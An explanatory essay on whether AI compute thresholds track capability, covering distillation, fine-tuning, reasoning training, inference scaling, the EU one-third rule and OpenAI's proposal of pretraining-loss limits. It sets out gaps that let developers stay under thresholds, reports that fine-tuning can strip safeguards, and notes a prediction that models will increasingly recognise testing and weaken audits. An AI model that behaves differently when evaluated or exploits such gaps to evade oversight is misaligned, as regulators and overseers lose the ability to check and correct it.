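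Much smaller training runs can work if another model supplies worked solutions to train on. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions, with solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. (AIME has only 30 questions, so the first gain means seven more correct answers.) Assuming 40% utilisation, the run used about 10^19 FLOP, which is three millionths of the compute Alibaba had used to train the model. Part of the gain came from getting the model to reason at greater length, which uses more compute for every question it answers.

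So little training on those 1,000 solutions can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics. It taught the model to reason at greater length with the mathematics it already knew.

The same reasoning implies that fine-tuning should be much less effective at supplying knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material, over ten times more than earlier defences had. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining tend to leave it in the weights, where later training can restore it. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of what these models had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that they would resist a run with 1% of the original compute.

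Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into a model.

### Whose compute counts?

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but doesn't explain in detail what that includes. The European Commission (2025) explained this in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As a general rule, a developer should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities and estimate the total to within 30%, but there are exceptions that matter a lot for inherited capability.

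| Compute | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training the model itself, including the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training another model whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
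| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

The developer may therefore leave out the largest item in the earlier example. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the developer would count the compute used to train the student and, under the general rule, the compute used to generate the teacher's predictions. Together these come to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the threshold.

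The treatment of discarded data is stricter. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Epoch AI estimates that generating Phi-4's synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Even if Phi-4's 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't include that compute, the total would be only about 10^24 FLOP.

A developer who buys or extracts text from a closed model can't easily follow these rules, because the compute used to generate the text depends on the model's size, which its owner keeps secret. The rules also create an odd incentive to publish synthetic data, since the compute used to generate it stops counting once anyone can get the data. The Commission excludes published synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from the rest of the public internet.

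Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on how its teacher's compute is counted. Meta trained Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model, with help from a much larger teacher called Behemoth. Figures Meta gave in April 2025 imply about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Maverick's own pretraining and about 5 × 10^25 for Behemoth's. Running Behemoth separately over all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens would have taken another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to put Maverick over the European threshold. Meta avoided most of that computation by training the two models together and reusing predictions that Behemoth was already making. Producing those predictions was part of Behemoth's training, which doesn't count toward Maverick's total, but Maverick also learned from them. The guidelines have no explicit rule for this case.

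Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would close the gap but create a worse problem, because every student of a 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP teacher would then be over the threshold, even one too small to write a coherent paragraph. The student's loss depends on its own size and data as well as on the teacher, so neither way of counting gives a FLOP figure that tracks what the student can do.

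The 2023 US executive order, as Epoch AI notes, did not count synthetic data at all.

### The one-third rule

When a company fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the fine-tuning compute to its total. Someone else who fine-tunes the model takes on the legal duties of a provider if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the compute that went into the original model as an indication of such a change. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

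The 405-billion-parameter Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which puts the line at 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. An outside company could train it on another five trillion tokens, using more compute than the threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider under this test. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would fall below the line by a factor of 33. The s1 fine-tuning run, on a smaller model, fell below that model's line by a factor of about 100,000.

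If the company crosses the threshold, it becomes the provider of a new model, and the new model counts as posing systemic risk because the original did. The company then has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an earlier version of the rule set a stricter limit for modifiers of the largest models, at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, whatever the size of the original. The final guidelines keep that figure only for modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original compute. Meta has published the compute figures for its 405-billion-parameter model, so anyone modifying it gets a higher limit. If Meta had kept them secret and outsiders couldn't estimate them, the limit would be almost four times lower.

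California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would also have used a fixed threshold, but a much higher one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have made it a distinct covered model.

The Commission chose a relative line because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed line would treat large and small models differently. That is a fair point about effort, but the rule is supposed to identify significant changes in capability, and Minerva's mathematics score almost quadrupled with 3.3% extra training. A relative line also lets people who modify the largest models, which regulators worry about most, use the most compute before they reach it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third line, and describes the criterion as mainly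 forward-looking.

Together, the two rules leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is over the threshold. But the first company's model was under the threshold, and the second company used slightly less than a third of the first company's compute, so on a plain reading neither has the duties that come with systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model on the basis of its capabilities if it noticed them.

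A regulator might well not notice a developer using distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check for this.

### Is there always a large model upstream?

Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that every inherited capability depends on an earlier large training run, which a threshold can catch, because a student needs a teacher and a fine-tuned model needs a base. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. The distillation results also support this reply, since distillation never gave an advantage when the budget had to include the teacher's compute.

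The reply works best when the upstream model stays on its owner's servers. A law can then require the owner to monitor for bulk copying, as Anthropic did. But monitoring is imperfect. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after millions of exchanges.

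The reply is much weaker for weights that are already public. A threshold can impose duties on a developer before release, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. After release, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone can use the 405-billion-parameter Llama or R1 as a teacher or a base, and R1 was never above the European threshold. The best open-weight model therefore sets a minimum for what people can build with very little compute, and that minimum rises with each stronger release.

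Borders cause a similar difficulty, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market. A company elsewhere could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, never offer it in Europe, and sell only a student there. The teacher's training doesn't count towards the student's total, so the student could enter the market without a presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines might cover some of these teachers, because they treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product sold in the EU. But it is debatable whether training a student is such a process, and European officials would have to learn that the teacher existed.

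The reply would be strongest under a hard ceiling that applied everywhere, such as one built into every chip. If nobody could train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, no student could learn from a teacher trained with more than that. A law that only attaches duties to large runs still allows such teachers, so it also has to control what happens to their outputs and weights.

Developers could get around even a universal ceiling if it applied to each run separately. A developer could train up to the limit, save the weights and start a second run from them, or several companies could take turns training the same model. A chip could add up the compute across these runs only if it had a trustworthy record of the weights' earlier training.

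## How much do reasoning training and inference-time compute add?

Reasoning training and inference-time compute (the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it) both raise capability without more pretraining. A threshold on training compute covers reasoning training but not inference. Published results rarely separate the two effects, because a model that has learned to reason at length also uses more compute per answer.

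### What reasoning training buys

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks with tests. The model generates many attempts at each problem, including its working, and the program marks them. Each training step then changes the weights to make the kind of working that succeeded more likely. Counting as for pretraining, each generated token takes about 2N operations, and each token used for training takes another 6N.

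The first models trained this way gained a lot from little compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of the company's first reasoning model, o1, set to reason for longer. GPT-4o scores 48% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and o1-high scores 77%. On the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, the score rises from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same amount of extra pretraining would barely have raised the scores. That o1 started from GPT-4o is a guess, but it fits figures from Kaplan, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which show about the same pretraining loss for both models.

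R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek published its method. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and used reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. Over 8,000 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. Both cases date from a time when few developers had tried the method at scale, so they probably show the gains that needed the least compute.

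Part of the gain from reasoning training comes from using training compute in place of inference-time compute. Suppose R1-Zero's base model had a 10% chance of solving each AIME problem. It would have solved about 81% of them if it had 16 tries at each and a way to recognise a right answer, which is more than the trained model solves in one try. Real success rates vary between problems, so the true figure would be lower, but the base model may already have had much of the ability.

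*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) split fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It measured pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one try, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 tries. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in every run, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Reinforcement learning mostly made those models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

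Greater reliability can still make new tasks feasible. A job with 100 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. This may be part of what Epoch AI means when it says that reinforcement learning lets models do things they could not do before with any amount of inference-time compute.

### How large is its share now?

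The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on how much is available. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that when compute is limited, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning works poorly on a weak model. As compute increases, further pretraining adds less, and a larger share should go to reinforcement learning.

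In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training can't keep growing that fast for long, because once it has gone from 10% of pretraining compute to 100%, another tenfold increase would multiply the compute for the whole run by more than five. According to Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining by July 2025, roughly 10^26 FLOP.

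Figures for 2026 are scarce. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was spent pretraining the base model, which is easier to do when the base model is small. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources now required for complete frontier post-training with those required for pretraining at the start of 2023. Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, says in Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that most of its work is now for reinforcement learning. These sources suggest that post-training now takes substantial resources, but none of them gives the split between pretraining and post-training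 compute for a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A split measured in FLOP also understates how much hardware reinforcement learning occupies. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their rated speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because most of reinforcement learning is generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. If a run split its FLOP equally between the two, reinforcement learning would take two thirds of the chip-hours. An inspector who converted all the chip-hours to FLOP at the pretraining rate would overestimate the run's total FLOP.

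Later gains seem to have taken more compute than the first ones. Ord thinks Grok 4 improved little for its 10^26 FLOP of post-training, and he blames the extreme inefficiency of reinforcement learning at the frontier. Epoch AI replies that there is little data on this and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers indirect evidence by breaking down the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company's rate of improvement doubled when it scaled up reasoning training. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with AI research.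 Noisy scores from two companies can't show which explanation is right, but if nostalgebraist is, reasoning training has sped up progress more than its early share of compute would suggest.

Compute used for reasoning training still counts towards a training threshold. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act treats inference during training as training compute. But a threshold counts each FLOP of reasoning training and pretraining as if it added the same amount of capability. The first 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than another 10^23 of pretraining, while the last 10^25 may add less than the same amount of pretraining.

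Reasoning training is also harder to detect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over a network anyone could join. This was possible because reinforcement learning needs less frequent communication between machines. The project used about four times as much compute to generate attempts as to update the weights. If compute was measured in FLOP, the model wrote about twelve tokens for each one it learned from. An inspector looking for the electrical signature of training would therefore see something like ordinary use for about 80% of the job.

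### Spending compute on an answer

Using more compute can improve a model's answers in several ways without changing its weights. The simplest is longer reasoning, in which the model writes out more intermediate steps before answering. Each extra token takes another 2N operations, plus an amount for attention that grows with the length of the text.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

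P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The user still needs a way to tell which answer is right. Software tests do this for programming, and proof checkers do it for formal mathematics. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see whether each attempt worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to test each answer in a laboratory, which is slow and expensive.

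Without a checker, the user can sample many answers and take the most common one. DeepSeek reports that voting over 64 answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 71% to 86.7%. But voting helps only when the right answer is already the model's most likely one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the example of a test with two possible answers to each question. The model is right more than half the time on half the questions, and less than half the time on the rest. With enough tries, voting gets the first group entirely right and the second entirely wrong, for a score of 50%, while a perfect checker would bring the score to 100%. When they fitted their mathematical model to two versions of Llama 3, the score with voting levelled off early while the score with a checker kept rising. The larger version's mistakes clustered more on a single wrong answer, which can make that answer win the vote.

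Even with a perfect checker, the formula is too optimistic if failures go together. An average success rate of 2% could mean that the model has a 2% chance on every question. It could also mean that the model always solves 2% of the questions and never solves the rest, in which case 100 tries are no better than one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues allow for this by assuming that only a fraction A of tasks are solvable at all:

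P(k) = A × (1 − average of (1 − p)^k over the solvable tasks)

However large k becomes, the result never exceeds A. To raise A, somebody has to improve the model or the method.

Search applies the checker to partial answers as well as finished ones, so the system can drop bad options early and use its compute on promising ones. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the same network without search was rated 3,055, about the level of a strong professional. By the usual interpretation of Elo ratings, the network without search would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games. But unlike Go, most tasks for language models have no exact rules or clear winner.

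Finally, a system can run many copies of a model, with some working on parts of a task and others checking the results. How well this works depends a lot on the scaffold around the models. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, the scaffold that turns Anthropic's Claude into a programming assistant, and to OpenAI's o3, which did significantly better with tools than without.

The test setup can greatly change a model's score even when training compute stays the same. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test's standard setup. On a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%, which ARC Prize verified. A regulator who had seen only the first score would have thought almost a third of the test was beyond the model.

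### Exchange rates and their limits

Drawing on a 2023 study by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that using ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats a thousandfold increase in inference as equal to about a hundredfold increase in training. If each tenfold increase in inference is worth a factor of m in training, then k times the inference gives

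equivalent training compute = C × m^(log₁₀ k)

The table applies this to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold.

| Value of ten times the inference | Basis | Equivalent at 100× | Equivalent at 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× the training | Low end of Ord's range | 9 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 4.6× | *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
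| 5.6× | Ord's worked example | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| 10× | High end of Ord's range | 10^26 | 10^28 |

To match a model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the model needs about 125 times the usual inference at the low rate and ten times at the high rate. The right-hand column is much less reliable than the one beside it because it assumes that the gains continue, and Ord says they often stop after a few orders of magnitude. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord doubts that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the normal compute on a model of GPT-4's level without a lot of new research.

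In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving once they use more compute per task than they did in training from models that keep improving, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". Without extrapolation, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning would do no better with a million. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 did not extrapolate, and that companies began to get past this limit only in the last year, perhaps only in some subjects.

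Tillman proposes two measurements. The ceiling is the multiple of the training amount at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond the training amount as a fraction of the gain the earlier trend predicts, so a slope of 0.5 means half the expected gain. Tillman takes the training amount from the 99th percentile of compute so one enormous practice task doesn't distort it. Ceilings are probably highest in subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. Tillman guesses that many models will have either no absolute ceiling or one at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the training amount.

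Outsiders can't easily measure either quantity because they don't know how much compute a company used per task in training. This makes tests of dangerous abilities harder to interpret. If performance is still rising when the testers' money runs out, the result is weak evidence of what someone with a hundred times the budget could do.

### Who would pay for it?

High running costs should discourage companies from using extra inference to get around a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that this makes every interaction with the system more expensive. Ord calculates that a company using a hundred times as much inference per task can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers.

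Ord concludes from this that stolen or freely downloadable weights become less valuable to anyone who wants to run a large business on them, because they still have to pay for inference. He also concludes that governments learn less by watching the largest data centres, because inference spreads across sites more easily than training does.

But the cost argument fails for someone with only a few tasks. Ord warns that a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a handful of questions and can pay for a huge increase in compute on each. Making 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100 chips running at 10% of their rated speed would finish in a little over a day. Epoch AI also objects that Ord may overstate how long cost will remain a barrier for anyone, since the price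 of reaching any given level of capability drops quickly.

Ord does not conclude that governments should give up training thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from more compute at inference, so the strongest systems are still likely to be large. This is a good reason to examine large models closely, but it gives no assurance about smaller ones.

### What can anyone still prove?

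Training is over by the time an inspector arrives, so a proof that a developer used less than 10^25 FLOP in training remains valid whatever happens later. The proof doesn't cover how people will use the model. Inference can continue for as long as anyone has the weights, so no inspection of past events can put an upper limit on total inference compute.

A provider can still meter what passes through its own service. *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy of inference-time governance, rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models. It classifies fifteen as deployable now, meaning that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. These fifteen matter most for measuring or limiting inference compute.

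| Mechanism | What it would do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting for each request | Record how much the model read and wrote | Deployable now |
| Account identity and request tracing | Link requests to a customer | Deployable now |
| Rate limits | Cap how fast each customer can use the model | Deployable now |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Show that a stated model ran in a protected environment | Near-term |
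| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Prove that a stated computation gave a stated output | Requires research |
| Certificate from the chip for each output | Tie an answer to the hardware that produced it | Requires research |
| Energy metering for each request | Give a separate check on the compute | Speculative |

The mechanisms in use today are mostly a company's own records, and mechanisms that would let an outsider check those records come later. An inspector can't convert a token count into FLOP without knowing the model's size, which providers often keep secret. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings cover large commercial services, not models people run on their own computers, and anyone who can fine-tune the weights can remove built-in restrictions. Ansari made the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven of them rated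 two more strictly.

Even perfect metering of each request would miss repeated sampling, because the tries can run independently. A user can send 100 tries from 100 accounts, or split them among several companies running the same open-weight model, and then compare the answers privately. Each company's records would be accurate, but none would show the total number of tries, k.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses making cloud companies responsible for detecting very large amounts of inference, with a trigger set above the total compute used to train the model. It concedes that this is more intrusive than watching for big training runs, since cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers are doing. The trigger would also flag the wrong customers. The 405-billion-parameter Llama took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, enough compute for it to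 write about 47 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A popular chatbot could reach that total through ordinary conversation, while the attacker with 10,000 attempts would use less than a 400,000th of it.

Another proposal is to change the measure. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

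Logarithms fit the evidence because capability tends to rise by similar steps with each tenfold increase in compute. The ratio b/a is an exchange rate. Ord's worked example corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0.75. The researchers call the measure imperfect, and it has at least three weaknesses.

They give no values for a and b, and the right values depend on the task, the method and whether the user has a checker. The sum can also grow without limit, although their own formula for repeated sampling has a ceiling. With Ord's weights, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP, which takes one H100 about three days, would score as high as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP if its user used 100 million times as much inference compute, but no known method achieves this.

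The most serious problem is deciding which inference compute C_inf should count. If it is the total for all users, a model would be rated more dangerous just because more people use it. If it is the amount for one task, it depends on the user, and the developer can't report it before release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly objects that any threshold that includes inference would apply to a way of using a model as well as to the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* tries to avoid this by counting only inference above the most efficient amount and converting it into training compute. A regulator would then have to know the conversion rate and the most efficient amount for each model.

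Ord's simpler fix is to keep the limit of 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Before release, a developer would know both how much pretraining compute a model used and whether it had that kind of post-training. But a developer could release a model between the two limits without that post-training and let users add it. For example, people outside Alibaba fine-tuned its Qwen2.5 model to reason at length with a 26-minute run that used about 10^19 FLOP.

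## Would pretraining loss be a better stand-in?

Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, comes between training compute and capability. A better training method lowers the loss without more compute, so a limit on loss would account for such improvements automatically. Suppose a new design or a better dataset lets a developer match the loss of a 10^26 FLOP model with only 10^25 FLOP. A loss limit would treat the two models alike, while a compute threshold between the two figures would cover only the 10^26 FLOP model.

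Using loss would also avoid some arguments about whose compute to count. An inspector can measure the loss of a distilled model, or of a model built on another company's weights, without knowing how much compute went into the teacher or the original model.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and published OpenAI's figures. Anthropic replied less than two weeks later with its own curve and several objections.

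### Calculating loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does the same for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

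L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of predicted tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct one. If the model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, L = 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, or 2.15 here, which means that on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" are other names for L.

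Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes (about 1,000 English characters) equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 320. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so the second model looks much better although it isn't.

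Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes the difference:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models come out at 0.29 bits per byte.

This matters for a limit that several companies share. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. With a limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to it than equally good OpenAI models. Several people at OpenAI replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They are right that converting to bits per byte is easy, but the results are comparable only if every company tests its models on the same text.

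### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits by using short codes for the tokens it expects. Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression. If so, loss could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence, no matter how much of the development work AI systems do themselves.

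The post gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

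A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. (If that probability were 40%, it would rise to 41% in the first case and 47% in the second.)

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, where the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. Going from 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and about thirteen and a half months at the new one, and newer models have already closed part of that gap.

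Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them. The post also predicts that the main methods of auditing models for dangerous behaviour will work less well, and that models will more often recognise when someone is testing them.

For these reasons Pachocki wants companies to agree in advance on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the safety arguments for them. The post also proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. Later limits would work the same way.

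Pachocki lists four weaknesses of pretraining loss, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) summarise in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Loss is hard to compare across companies, is detached from the kind of evaluation that developers use to decide what to do, and leaves out advances made after pretraining. Also, nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on a given text.

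When the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how large an improvement a small fall in loss is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a tenth of the remaining error. If the floor is 0.60, the same fall removes a fifth. With the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the fall would take about twice the compute in the first case and more than four times in the second. A company choosing between limits of 0.70 and 0.68 wouldn't know which case applied.

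### Did progress really speed up?

The factor of seven depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its loss figures for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's larger vocabulary usually produces fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the figures would hide some of the progress OpenAI made before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration, although the steep fall in loss in 2026 would still need an explanation.

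Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. One possible cause is that developers have trained newer models on more code, which would lower their loss on a test set made of code even if they had improved less elsewhere. thezvi doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set probably distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts each model's measured loss, because every model predicted the same text.

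If the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that it fits what was already known about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI caught up on delayed work and used computing capacity it had not yet put into a large pretraining run. A company can do that only once, so loss should fall more slowly afterwards. gw is not certain of this but treats it as the default explanation.

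Anthropic's curve gives some support to both sides. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, its curve should bend more sharply than Anthropic's. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic.

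Scores on capability tests show no matching break. GPT-4.5 scores about ten points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its loss is about 0.028 lower. If that ratio held generally, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add more than 50 points a year. Epoch AI's estimates for the frontier are much lower, at 16.6 points a year in the trend that Ivanov cites in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and 14 in the analysis mentioned earlier. One pair of models is far too little to establish the ratio, but a gap this wide needs explaining.

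Techkoll describes a possible explanation from a note that three METR researchers published on 5 December. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length. Progress in this skill can raise test scores even when loss hardly changes, and the balance between improvements in loss and in this skill has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Capability indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so the indices reflect both. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. If it is right, loss alone would have missed much of OpenAI's earlier progress, and the indices could understate how much has changed since February.

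### Same loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The reply includes Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes the curve as running from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Even that comparison is rough, because a tokenizer that produces more tokens shrinks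 both the loss per token and every change in it.

Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, including reasoning training. The table uses the figures that oaoage reproduces from the reply. AECI is Anthropic's capability index. The middle column shows the typical probability that each model assigns to the correct token, calculated from its loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability | AECI |
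|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
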